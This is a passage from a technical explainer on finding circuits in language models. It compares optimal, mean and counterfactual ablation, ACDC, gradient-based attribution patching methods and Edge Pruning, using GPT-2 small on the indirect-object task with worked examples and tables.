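They don't claim that optimal ablation removes all spoofing. A good constant might convey no information about the prompt, or represent a compromise between many possible prompts. But if a component always sends a strong and exact signal, there may be no value that has a neutral effect on later components. Even the best constant then gives the model false information, and $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$ is larger than the loss from deletion alone.

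### Finding the constant

There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson search for it with stochastic gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks:

1. Set the constant to the component's average over the task.
2. Run a small batch of prompts through the full model, then through the model with the constant in place.
3. Compute the divergence between the two sets of predictions and its gradient with respect to the constant.
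4. Move the constant a small step in the direction that lowers the divergence, leaving the model's weights alone.
5. Repeat with new batches.

The average is a natural starting point because it is the best constant for a linear model under squared loss. Li and Janson describe optimal ablation as an extension of mean ablation to nonlinear models. Both methods replace a component's varying values with a single estimate. Mean ablation uses the average, which is the estimate closest to the values themselves, while optimal ablation uses the constant whose effect on the output is closest to theirs. When later layers are strongly nonlinear, the average can be an arbitrarily poor choice.

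For an attention head, they fit the constant before the head's final matrix maps its result into the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, the constant therefore has 64 numbers instead of 768, and it can't write in directions that the head can't reach. In their tests of single components, they fit one constant for each token position, pooling the later positions as they do for mean ablation. They don't replace the value at the padding token that begins every prompt, because it is always the same and so carries no information.

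Gradient descent can stop at a constant that is only locally optimal. The measured score is therefore an upper bound on the true $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$, and may be inflated by the search's failure to find the best constant.

Some methods for shrinking networks already did something similar. They multiplied a block's output by a factor, added a trained constant, and pushed the factor towards zero during training. When the factor reached zero, only the constant remained. Li and Janson's contribution was to use such a constant to measure the importance of any component or edge, not just a block.

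### Results for single components

Li and Janson scored all 156 attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, using six kinds of ablation. Their reference was counterfactual ablation with random names, which they consider the earlier method least affected by spoofing. In the table, "counterfactual mean" is the average over the counterfactual prompts.

| Ablation | Rank correlation with counterfactual | Average Δ | Optimal Δ as a share of this Δ, median component |
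|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 0.0584 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 0.0405 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 0.0559 | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.833 | 0.0412 | 31.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 0.0035 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 0.0296 | 88.9% |

Rank correlation is 1 when two methods put the components in the same order. Optimal ablation came closest to the counterfactual order, although its fit used no counterfactual prompts. Zero ablation was furthest from that order.

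If the argument is right, the last column shows the share of each score that comes from spoofing. For the median component, this is 89% of the zero-ablation score, 67% of the mean-ablation score and 82% of the resample score. The proof already implies that optimal ablation gives lower scores than these three methods, so the only new finding is how much lower they are.

The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, so comparing it with optimal ablation is more informative. Counterfactual ablation preserves some information about the prompt, yet for the median component it did slightly more damage than optimal ablation. In their conference slides, Li and Janson call this evidence that most of the loss comes from spoofing.

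The averages in the table differ much more than the medians. Optimal ablation's average score is only 12% of the counterfactual average, although for at least half of the components its score is about 89% or more of the counterfactual score. The gap must therefore be concentrated in components with high counterfactual scores. These components matter most in a search for circuits, and the two methods give very different effect sizes for them, even if both produce the same ranking.

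A high correlation with counterfactual ablation shows that optimal ablation gives a similar ranking in a case where good counterfactual prompts are available. This is a reason to try optimal ablation where they are not, but it can't show that optimal ablation is the better of the two.

### When counterfactual prompts don't work

A counterfactual prompt should match the original token by token, except where the relevant information lies. Li and Janson give examples where this is difficult. Adding "not" to "Paris is a city in the country of" shifts every later token by one position, so each of those positions receives a value computed for a different word. Reversing two steps in a set of directions changes the tokens at many positions. A misspelled word may split into several tokens when the correct spelling is a single token.

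They also want to study behaviours much broader than IOI, such as arithmetic or keeping a sentence grammatical, on text that wasn't written for the purpose. Such prompts share no template, but fitting an optimal constant requires only a sample of prompts, and the same constant can be used at every position. Li and Janson use a single constant per component in their circuit search, and fit the constants and the circuit jointly.

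Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with a set of school science questions in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods. They could change the order or labels of the answer choices, but left out counterfactuals that changed a question's meaning because the questions shared no template.

Still, a counterfactual prompt lets researchers choose which information to remove. Mueller and colleagues point out that the counterfactual largely defines the task. If it replaces a name in an IOI sentence with a random one, for example, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name. An optimal constant removes everything that varies across the prompts, including the name, its position and the template. The constant can't separate the name signal from the position signal in the S-inhibition heads unless researchers also build a set of prompts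 in which only one of them varies. The two methods can therefore measure different things, and neither can fully replace the other.

### Whether the constant supplies part of the answer

A total ablation may keep what all the task's prompts have in common. In IOI, the next token should always be a name, so a constant can push the model towards names in general. The example below illustrates this problem and does not come from Li and Janson.

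Suppose the vocabulary contains only "Mary", "John" and "the", and each name is the right answer on half of the prompts. One component adds directly to the logits. It raises both names relative to "the", and raises the right name more than the wrong one. The rest of the model contributes the same logits on every prompt.

| Replacement | Right name | Wrong name | "the" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
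| None | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Zero | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Mean | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Optimal | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The scores of 0.59 and 0.25 differ because zero ablation removes the component's push towards names and the optimal constant restores it. Li and Janson's reasoning would count this difference as spoofing, but zero ablation hasn't given the model false information about the prompt. In a model where other components supplied the push, a component that only chose between the names would also get an optimal score of 0.25, so optimal ablation doesn't distinguish it from a component that does both.

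Mean ablation has the same limitation, but the limitation is greater under optimal ablation because the fitted constant can push the output more strongly than the component's average does. In the example, the two names together get 80% of the probability under optimal ablation and 73% under mean ablation.

This is harmless if the goal is to explain how the model chooses between two names, but not if it is to explain how the model predicts that a name comes next. For the second goal, researchers could add sentences in which no name should follow. A constant push would then cause errors on those sentences, so the component would get a higher score.

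Li and Janson address a related concern that fitting many constants at once could act like fine-tuning and teach the model the task again. They argue that constants add no computation to the model because they can't transform anything it has computed from a prompt. They also tested this on random circuits with 400 to 500 edges, fitting constants for everything outside each circuit. On IOI, these circuits had an average divergence of 2.72, compared with 0.18 for a circuit found by their search algorithm. The gap is about 100 times the standard deviation among the random circuits.

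This is good evidence that constants can't produce the behaviour from unrelated parts of the model, though they may still contribute to it. Random circuits had a divergence of 4.53 with mean ablation, so fitting the constants removed a large part of the damage even in random circuits. That improvement could come from less spoofing or from a general push towards names. Li and Janson also fitted these constants for only 200 batches, compared with 10,000 in a full run, though a smaller check suggested that more training would not help the random circuits much.

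### Values the model never produces

The optimal constant $a^*$ may be a value that the component never takes. In the example above, the optimal constant favours neither name, although the component always favours one. Mueller and colleagues note that researchers in several earlier studies prefer counterfactual values because the component actually produces them on some prompt.

Li and Janson reply that almost every ablation puts the model as a whole in an unnatural state, so what matters is how later components respond to the replacement value. This is a fair defence against the charge that optimal ablation is unusually artificial, but it gives less assurance that the fitted constant works through the model's normal computation. The constant could instead work through a normally inactive unit, as in Grant and colleagues' small classifier, and a search based only on the output would also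 count that as a success. Because optimal ablation chooses its constant by the output, it may be more likely than mean ablation to find such a route, though this is an inference, not a measured effect.

For single neurons, Pochinkov (2024) instead proposed "peak ablation", which replaces a neuron's activation with its modal activation, roughly the value it takes most often. Researchers can calculate this value without gradient descent, and it stays close to what the neuron normally does. Pochinkov also compared methods by how much they harm performance, so Li and Janson are not the only ones to judge an ablation by how little harm it does. But a common value can still be misleading, and the proof shows that for a given neuron and task, no fixed value, including the modal one, scores below the optimal constant.

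### Best performance and actual use

The fourth condition changes the question from how the model uses a component to how well it could perform without it, and the answers can differ. Statisticians who study the importance of input variables make a similar distinction between how well the best possible predictor could do without a variable and how much one particular predictor relies on it. Li and Janson place their work in the second group because they want to explain one model. But optimal ablation also resembles the first approach, because it chooses the most favourable value for the missing component, though it keeps the model's weights fixed.

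They acknowledge a risk that the constant may bring out a mechanism the model didn't previously use for the task, especially if there are several ways to reach the same answer. They think this is unlikely for a sufficiently complex task, because a model that kept many unused mechanisms would waste capacity.

The IOI circuit is a reason to doubt that reply, at least for simple tasks. Any ablation of the name movers can trigger their backups. But if some constants trigger them more effectively than others, a search for the lowest loss will tend to select those constants. The ablated head would then look unimportant even if it contributes heavily to the answer in a normal run.

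Li and Janson describe $\Delta_{\text{opt}}$ as a test of the hypothesis that a component provides no relevant information for the task. If the score is near zero, replacing the component's real values with one fixed value works about as well as keeping them. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't need the values to vary, but it doesn't show that the model normally ignores the variation.

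Li and Janson suggest an extension that would reveal more about what the component does. Researchers could fit a small number of constants instead of one and use whichever works best on each prompt. If two constants were enough to bring the loss near zero, the component might be sorting prompts into two classes. For a head that signals which of two names came first, this would be more informative than a single score.

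Results from another setting also show that a replacement can do less damage without giving a better measurement. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested circuits by keeping only the components its method had identified and replacing all the others. The original prediction survived in 33% of cases with zero ablation but only 3% with resampling. The paper attributes zero ablation's advantage to a cause unrelated to the circuit. This doesn't refute Li and Janson's argument, since resampling may well have caused more spoofing, and the experiment didn't include optimal ablation.

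### Whether researchers have adopted it

Li and Janson are more cautious in an appendix than in their earlier abstract. They say there may be no rigorous way to prove that one measure of importance is correct, and that they rely partly on how useful theirs is in applications.

Later work has not settled on optimal ablation. Li and Subramani list it among the alternatives to zero ablation, but they chose mean ablation to check their results. Gong and colleagues checked theirs with zero, mean, resample and Gaussian replacements. On IOI, their baseline of ablating one head at a time scored from 0.603 with zero ablation to 0.753 with mean ablation, so the choice of replacement still noticeably affects the score.

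Mueller and colleagues included optimal constants in their benchmark. The resulting circuits scored about as well as those found with mean ablation and worse than those found with counterfactual ablation. They expected the counterfactual circuits to score best because they evaluated every circuit with counterfactual ablation. They fitted the constants to minimise cross-entropy loss on the task, separately from the circuit search, so the benchmark did not test Li and Janson's full method.

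Computation is another obstacle. For mean ablation, researchers can compute the averages for every component in the same runs. Optimal ablation requires a separate fit for each component they score, or 156 fits for GPT-2 small, and a new set of fits for every task. Mueller and colleagues found that the running time became impractical as models grew, and reported results with optimal constants only for their smaller models.

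## Finding circuits by scoring edges

An importance score measures the damage from one ablation, but a circuit is a set of edges. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges to choose from, and one way to choose is to score every edge and keep those with high scores. Some methods ablate each edge in turn. Others estimate all the scores at once from gradients, which is much faster but less accurate.

### The ACDC algorithm

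ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) automates the kind of search that Wang and colleagues did by hand, working back from the output. Arthur Conmy and colleagues introduced it in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The user supplies pairs of clean and counterfactual prompts and a threshold τ, and the algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. Take the full graph as the current circuit $H$.
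2. Order the components from the output back to the input.
3. At each component, test the incoming edges one at a time. Replace the edge's value with its counterfactual value, keep every edge dropped so far ablated as well, and run the model.
4. Drop the edge for good if the KL divergence from the full model $M$ rises by less than τ:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(M \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\text{KL}}(M \,\|\, H) < \tau .$$

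5. After testing every edge, return those that remain.

The score in step 4 is the edge's importance in the current circuit, not in the full model, so it depends on which edges ACDC has already removed. ACDC never restores an edge, even if a later removal would have made it important. But working backwards has the advantage that once a component has lost all its outgoing edges, its inputs can't affect the output, so its incoming edges score zero and ACDC removes them too.

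### A run on four edges

Suppose an input feeds two components, A and B, which both feed the output. Both components equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. The output is the larger of $3A$ and $2B$, which is 3 in the full model. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the loss be the squared difference from 3 instead of the KL divergence.

With a threshold of 2, and A's edge visited before B's, the search goes like this:

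1. Ablating A → output lowers the output to 2. The loss rises from 0 to 1, which is less than 2, so the edge goes.
2. Ablating B → output now lowers the output to 0. The loss rises from 1 to 9, so the edge stays.
3. Ablating input → A changes nothing, because A no longer reaches the output. The edge goes.
4. Ablating input → B sets B to 0 and again raises the loss by 8, so the edge stays.

The circuit is input → B → output, with a loss of 1. If the search had visited B's edge first, it would have dropped that edge without increasing the loss and kept the path through A, with a loss of 0.

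| Threshold | A's edge first | B's edge first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | path through A, loss 0 | path through A, loss 0 |
| 2 | path through B, loss 1 | path through A, loss 0 |
| 10 | no edges, loss 9 | no edges, loss 9 |

At a threshold of 2, each order gives a circuit of two edges, but the circuits share no edges and one is worse. The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total damage, so thousands of small increases can add up to a large loss.

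Conmy and colleagues encountered the same problem in a real model. On a task about repeated sequences in a two-layer transformer, they got better results when they visited the heads in each layer in increasing order of index. The index is just a label, so ideally the order should not matter.

### What ACDC found in GPT-2 small

In one run on IOI with a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC kept nine heads, all in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found. The run used 50 prompts from a single template and took eight minutes on one GPU. On Greater-Than, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of them in the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. Together, these edges covered all five of that circuit's component types.

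The IOI run missed both negative name movers. A much lower threshold, about 0.004, recovered them, but the circuit grew to 443 edges and included heads that Wang and colleagues had not listed, such as 9.2 and 11.11. These extra heads could be mistakes by the algorithm or omissions from the hand-made circuit.

Conmy and colleagues also varied the threshold and compared the share of the hand-made circuit's edges that ACDC recovered with the share of other edges it wrongly kept. They summarised each set of results as an area under a curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On IOI, ACDC scored 0.869 with KL divergence and 0.589 with logit difference. On Greater-Than, it scored 0.853 with KL divergence and 0.461 with the task's own measure.

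A search for a high logit difference discards the parts of the model that lower it. With this measure, ACDC didn't recover the negative name movers at any threshold, and some of its small circuits had logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model.

We don't know exactly which edges belong in the reference circuits. Wang and colleagues mainly identified heads and classes of heads. To turn their account into a list of edges, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one class to every head in the classes it feeds, and added the MLP blocks. This gave 1,041 edges, many of which nobody had tested individually.

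### Attribution patching

ACDC has to run the model for every edge it tests. Neel Nanda proposed a faster approximation called attribution patching, which estimates the effect of an ablation from a gradient. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applied it to edges and called the result edge attribution patching (EAP).

Consider an edge from component $u$ to component $v$. It carries $z_u$ on the clean prompt, and the ablation would replace this with the counterfactual value $z'_u$. Let $L(e)$ be the loss when the edge carries the value $e$ and the rest of the model runs on the clean prompt as usual. For a small change, a straight line through the clean value approximates the loss:

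$$L(z'_u) \approx L(z_u) + (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla L(z_u) .$$

The estimated effect of the ablation is therefore

$$L(z'_u) - L(z_u) \approx (z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L ,$$

where $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of $v$. This can stand in for the gradient with respect to the edge because the input of $v$ is the sum of its incoming edges. Nudging one edge by some amount has the same effect as nudging the whole input by that amount.

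All the edges into $v$ thus share one gradient, and all the edges out of $u$ share one difference in activation. A forward pass on each prompt in a pair gives all the differences, and a single backward pass gives all the gradients. Each edge then needs only one dot product. EAP averages the absolute value of the result over many pairs of prompts and keeps the edges with the highest averages.

KL divergence doesn't work as the loss here. It is at its minimum in the clean run, so every gradient there is zero and every edge would score zero. Syed and colleagues used logit difference and similar measures instead.

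### Where the estimate fails

A straight line is a poor approximation when the function is flat at the clean value and steep further away. The name mover that puts nearly all its attention on "Mary" is an example. If $s$ is the difference between its attention scores for "Mary" and "John", and it ignores every other word, the softmax gives "Mary" a weight of

$$\sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}} .$$

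Suppose $s$ is 6 on the clean prompt and −6 on the counterfactual one. The ablation then completely redirects the head, lowering the weight on "Mary" from 0.998 to 0.002, a change of −0.995. But the slope at $s = 6$ is only 0.0025, so attribution patching predicts a change of $-12 \times 0.0025$, or −0.03, which is 3% of the actual change.

The estimate can also be too large. Syed and colleagues compared estimated effects with those of real ablations on a task of completing a Python function's documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects and were typically about twice as large. For the worst outliers, the effect levelled off as the edge's value moved towards the counterfactual one, so the initial slope overestimated the total effect.

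EAP's circuits still matched the hand-made ones better than ACDC's did on two of the three tasks tested. Selecting edges requires only a rough ranking, so bad estimates do little harm as long as the important edges stay near the top. But an important edge can fall to the bottom if its slope is near zero, and most of the later fixes address that failure.

### Averaging gradients along a path

One fix is to measure the slope at several points on the straight line between the two values, instead of only at the clean value. With enough points, the average slope multiplied by the distance between the values equals the exact change. The table shows the results for the name mover, where the correct answer is −0.995.

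| Slope measured at | Average slope | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (attribution patching) | 0.0025 | −0.03 |
| 6 and −6 | 0.0025 | −0.03 |
| 6 and 0 | 0.126 | −1.51 |
| 6, 3.6, 1.2, −1.2 and −3.6 | 0.082 | −0.98 |

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, used this idea in a method called EAP-IG. The initials IG stand for integrated gradients, an older technique for finding which parts of an input matter to a network. With $m$ steps, the score of an edge is

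$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and counterfactual prompts. The model runs on a blend of the two prompts at each step, which would be impossible with words but is easy with vectors. With one step, the method reduces to EAP. It also works with KL divergence, because the blended prompts give gradients that aren't zero.

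Blending the prompts takes little compute because one run serves every edge, but it changes all the activations together, whereas in the table only a single value changed. EAP-IG's scores therefore need not approach the true ablation effects, even with many steps. This is consistent with the results of Hanna and colleagues, who ablated each edge of GPT-2 small for comparison. EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's, and its ranking of all the edges was further from the true one. But its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the true effects on all six tasks, higher than EAP's each time, and it was better at identifying roughly the top 50 edges.

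They used five steps, although three were enough in their tests. Averaging the gradients from only the clean and counterfactual prompts worked about as well on five of the six tasks. That average fails completely when an edge is flat at both ends, as with the name mover in the table, so few of the edges that mattered in those five tasks can have been like that.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, argue that a straight path still puts too many steps in flat regions. For one edge on IOI, they found gradients close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. Their method instead builds the path one step at a time from the clean activation, each time moving in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output with the counterfactual activation. It then averages the gradients along this path and multiplies the average by the difference in activation,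 as before.

The EAP-GP paper reports circuits up to 17.7% more faithful than those from earlier gradient methods, on GPT-2 models of three sizes. Its explanation is less convincing than the result. A flat stretch of the path contributes almost nothing to the true change, so including it is not an error in itself, and five evenly spaced points were enough for the name mover. On a curved path, an exact calculation would multiply each gradient by the step taken at that point. EAP-GP instead multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line difference, so its scores are better treated as a useful way to rank edges than as estimates of ablation effects.

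### Repairing the gradient itself

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) instead looked for the places where the gradient fails. They score components rather than edges, and they score each head's queries and keys separately. Their method, AtP\*, makes two corrections to attribution patching.

The first deals with flat attention. AtP\* inserts the counterfactual query or key, recomputes the attention weights exactly, and uses a gradient only from that point on. For the name mover, it would start from the true change in attention of −0.995 instead of the estimate of −0.03. Recomputing the weights for all the queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

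The second deals with effects that nearly cancel. Suppose a component adds 10 to the output directly and takes away 9 through later layers, so its total effect is 1. If the gradient overstates the second part by 10%, the estimate becomes $10 - 9.9 = 0.1$, and an important component looks negligible. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. Blocking the layer that carries the opposing effect removes the cancellation.

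Kramár and colleagues use the scores to decide which components to ablate first. Ablating a component measures its actual effect, which catches any that the estimate ranked too high. They may never reach a component that was ranked too low, so they also ablate random groups of the remaining components to put an upper bound on what the search could have missed.

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which changes the backward pass by treating some input-dependent quantities as constants. For example, GPT-2's MLP blocks use the GELU function, which multiplies $x$ by $\Phi(x)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $x$. At $x = -0.75$, the slope of GELU is almost exactly zero, so attribution patching predicts almost no effect from any change in $x$. RelP instead holds $\Phi(x)$ constant at 0.23 and uses that as the slope.

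If the counterfactual value is 0, GELU's output changes by 0.17, and RelP predicts this exactly. If it is 1, the output changes by 1.01 and RelP predicts 0.40. That is still a large error, but the unit no longer looks irrelevant.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models, the largest of which was Qwen2-7B. RelP's scores were closer to the effects of real ablations than attribution patching's were. The biggest gains were for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the real effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

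One of the method's rules treats attention weights as constants. Where it applies, no score passes back through a head's queries or keys, because these affect the output only by changing the attention weights. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads act mainly through the name movers' queries, so the rule would hide most of their effect.

### What each method costs

The table gives the number of passes for one pair of prompts in GPT-2 small.

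| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | about 32,500 | none | edges |
| EAP | 2 | 1 | edges |
| EAP-IG, five steps | 6 | 5 | edges |
| EAP-GP | about 1 per step | about 2 per step | edges |
| AtP\* | 2, plus less than 2 for attention | 13 | components |
| RelP | 2 | 1 | components |

The entry for EAP-GP is based on the assumption that the same path can be used for every edge. If each component needed its own path, the method would take many times more compute. RelP could also score edges, since it changes only the gradient in the formula.

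ACDC tests each edge once, so the number of passes it needs grows with the number of edges, or roughly with the square of the number of components, and not exponentially with the number of components, as Syed and colleagues say. That is far too many passes for a large model, where each pass is also slower. The gradient methods need the same number of passes however many edges there are, except that AtP\* needs one more for each layer.

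### Larger models

Most of these methods were developed on GPT-2 small, but researchers have since applied them to larger models. Hanna and colleagues repeated their comparison of EAP and EAP-IG on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, but left out the circuits based on real ablations because these required too much compute.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, worked with models of up to nine billion parameters, scoring attention heads and neurons instead of edges. They add the next term of the approximation, which accounts for how the slope itself changes. If $\delta$ is the change in activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure, the estimate becomes

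$$\delta^\top \nabla L + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta .$$

A second backward pass gives the extra term without computing the whole matrix. For the name mover, this improves the estimate from −0.03 to −0.21. That is still far from −0.995 because the curve bends too sharply for a single correction. Splitting the change into five smaller steps and correcting each one gives −0.99.

They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects:

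| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

The correction worked well on IOI in Llama but hardly at all on factual recall. The factual prompts were also harder because their counterfactuals replaced a word with a random token, while the IOI counterfactuals swapped names. On Pythia, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error.

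Errors of this size can change which heads are included in a circuit. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11, a previous-token head in Wang and colleagues' circuit, has the seventh-largest true effect on IOI, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The correction moved it up to 12th.

This method needs separate backward passes for each component, unlike the methods in the cost table. On the models with at least eight billion parameters, one correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task. Zhang and Wang suggest saving time by correcting only components whose second-order term is large compared with the first-order term. This should help mainly when the correction has several steps, because finding those components already requires computing the second-order term.

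### From scores to a circuit

ACDC returns a circuit directly, but the gradient methods return a score for each edge. The simplest way to turn these scores into a circuit is to keep the $k$ edges with the highest absolute scores. Absolute values matter because edges from the negative name movers lower the logit difference and would otherwise rank last.

The top $k$ edges don't always form a connected circuit. A component may keep an outgoing edge but lose all its incoming ones, in which case everything it receives comes from the counterfactual prompt and its output is the same as if it had been ablated. A component with no outgoing edges can't affect the prediction. Researchers prune both kinds of component, along with their edges, so the final circuit may have far fewer than $k$ edges.

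Hanna and colleagues avoid part of this problem by growing the circuit greedily from the output. At each step, they add the edge with the highest absolute score among those that lead into a component already in the circuit. Every edge then has a route to the output, but it may still lack a route from the input. They found that this method gave more faithful circuits than taking the top $k$ edges, and Zhang and colleagues adopted it for EAP-GP.

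It didn't fix EAP's failure on subject–verb agreement, where the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", not "is". EAP gave too low a score to the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block. Its circuits of 100 and 200 edges had so many components without inputs that pruning removed everything.

Even with perfect scores and a connected graph, the edges with the highest individual scores may not form the best set. Suppose a path of three edges adds 3 to a model's output, and ablating any one of them removes all 3. Two other edges run directly from the input to the output and add 2 and 1, so the full output is 6. With squared loss, each edge on the path scores 9, and the direct edges score 4 and 1.

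For a circuit of two edges, both top-$k$ and greedy selection choose two of the path's three edges. These contribute nothing without the third, so the output is 0 and the loss is 36. The two direct edges have the lowest scores, but keeping them instead gives an output of 3 and a loss of 9. Backups cause the opposite problem, because each may score zero even though the model needs one of them.

In general, the effect of ablating two edges together is approximately

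$$\Delta_{ij} \approx \Delta_i + \Delta_j + \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\, \delta_j ,$$

where the last term measures how changing one edge alters the effect of changing the other. Single scores leave it out. GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges, so measuring this term for all of them isn't practical, and larger groups have interactions of their own.

Results from Hanna and colleagues suggest that this matters in practice. They also built circuits from the true effect of ablating each edge, which removes the approximation error but still scores edges one at a time. On IOI, measured by logit difference, these circuits recovered more than 80% of the model's performance, while EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 60%. But on a task where the model completes "diamonds, and other" with a word such as "gems", EAP-IG with KL divergence found a circuit of 2,000 edges that matched the model's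 performance, and the circuits based on true effects did not. Hanna and colleagues caution that the EAP-IG circuit may perform well partly because it leaves out heads that work against the right answer.

ACDC accounts for some interactions because it measures each edge after removing others, and it needs less compute on a small graph. Syed and colleagues therefore recommend running EAP first to discard most of the edges, then running ACDC on the rest. The combination recovered the hand-made circuit better than EAP alone on the Python documentation task.

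## Finding circuits by learning which edges to keep

Scoring edges one at a time misses sets of edges that matter only together, and ACDC's circuit can depend on the order in which it tests edges. Other methods optimize all the edges at once. They give each edge a coefficient between 0 (ablated) and 1 (kept), then adjust the coefficients by gradient descent while the model's weights stay fixed.

Take an edge that carries $z_u$ on the clean prompt and would carry $z'_u$ if ablated. With coefficient $\alpha_e$, it carries the mixture

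$$\alpha_e z_u + (1 - \alpha_e)\, z'_u .$$

Write $M^{\alpha}$ for the model with every edge mixed in this way. The search looks for the coefficients that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_X\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(M(X) \,\|\, M^{\alpha}(X)\big) + \lambda \sum_e \alpha_e .$$

The first term is the circuit's loss, and the second adds a penalty of λ for each edge kept. The last example in the previous section shows the effect of this penalty. In that example, a path of three edges adds 3 to the output, two direct edges add 2 and 1 respectively, and the loss is the squared difference between the output and 6.

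| Price per edge | Best circuit | Edges | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | everything | 5 | 0 |
| 1 to 4 | the path and the direct edge that adds 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 to 7 | both direct edges | 2 | 9 |
| 7 to 20 | the direct edge that adds 2 | 1 | 16 |
| above 20 | nothing | 0 | 36 |

For penalties between 4 and 7, the best circuit is the pair of direct edges that selection by individual scores missed. But no penalty gives a circuit of three edges, and raising the penalty slightly past 4 halves the circuit's size. The table lists the best circuit at each penalty, which gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find.

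### Why coefficients stall

Gradient descent on the coefficients often stops with many of them between 0 and 1. Suppose an edge with coefficient $\alpha$ contributes a loss of $(1-\alpha)^2$ and a penalty of $0.5\alpha$. The total is 0.5 if the edge is kept ($\alpha = 1$) and 1 if it is ablated ($\alpha = 0$), so the edge belongs in the circuit. But the total is lowest at $\alpha = 0.75$, where it is 0.44, so gradient descent weakens the edge to reduce the penalty rather than fully keeping or ablating it. Rounding thousands of such coefficients at the end could give a circuit that behaves very differently from the model with fractional coefficients.

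Sampling avoids this. Let θ be the probability of keeping the edge, and on each run either keep it or ablate it completely. The expected total is now

$$0.5\,\theta + 1 \cdot (1 - \theta) = 1 - 0.5\,\theta ,$$

a straight line with its minimum at $\theta = 1$. If the other edges' probabilities are held fixed, the expected total is always a straight line in θ, so the search gains nothing by stopping partway.

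The difficulty is that an all-or-nothing draw has no gradient. In 2018, Louizos and colleagues got round this with the HardConcrete distribution, which they used to make networks smaller. It produces exact zeros and ones as well as values in between. With the settings used in Edge Pruning, a later method for finding circuits, each draw works as follows:

1. Draw a random number $U$ between 0 and 1.
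2. Compute $s = \sigma\!\left(\tfrac{2}{3} \ln \tfrac{U}{1-U} + \phi\right)$, where σ is the logistic function and φ is the edge's adjustable parameter.
3. Stretch the result to $1.2s - 0.1$, which lies between −0.1 and 1.1.
4. Replace anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.

Any $s$ below 1/12 gives a coefficient of exactly 0, and any $s$ above 11/12 gives exactly 1. In between, the coefficient changes smoothly with φ, so gradient descent can adjust φ. As φ becomes very high or very low, nearly all the draws fall at one end of the range.

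### From Subnetwork Probing to Edge Pruning

Cao, Sanh and Rush adapted this technique to interpretability in 2021. Their method, Subnetwork Probing, learns which of a model's weights are enough to perform a task. Conmy and colleagues applied it to whole components to compare it with ACDC, and it did worse than ACDC.

In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Adithya Bhaskar and colleagues moved the coefficients to the edges. Normally every component reads the same running sum, but with coefficients on the edges, each component needs its own mixture of clean and counterfactual values. Edge Pruning therefore stores the outputs of all earlier components and computes a separate sum for each component that reads them, which takes more memory.

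Small circuits were hard to find with coefficients on the edges alone. Bhaskar and colleagues added a coefficient for each component, which multiplies those of all its outgoing edges, so the search can discard many edges at once. They also replaced the fixed penalty with one that adjusts to keep the share of edges removed close to a target, which rises during training.

They compared the methods on IOI prompts from 30 templates, with each method removing about 96.6% of the edges:

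| Method | KL divergence, 200 prompts | Time | KL divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

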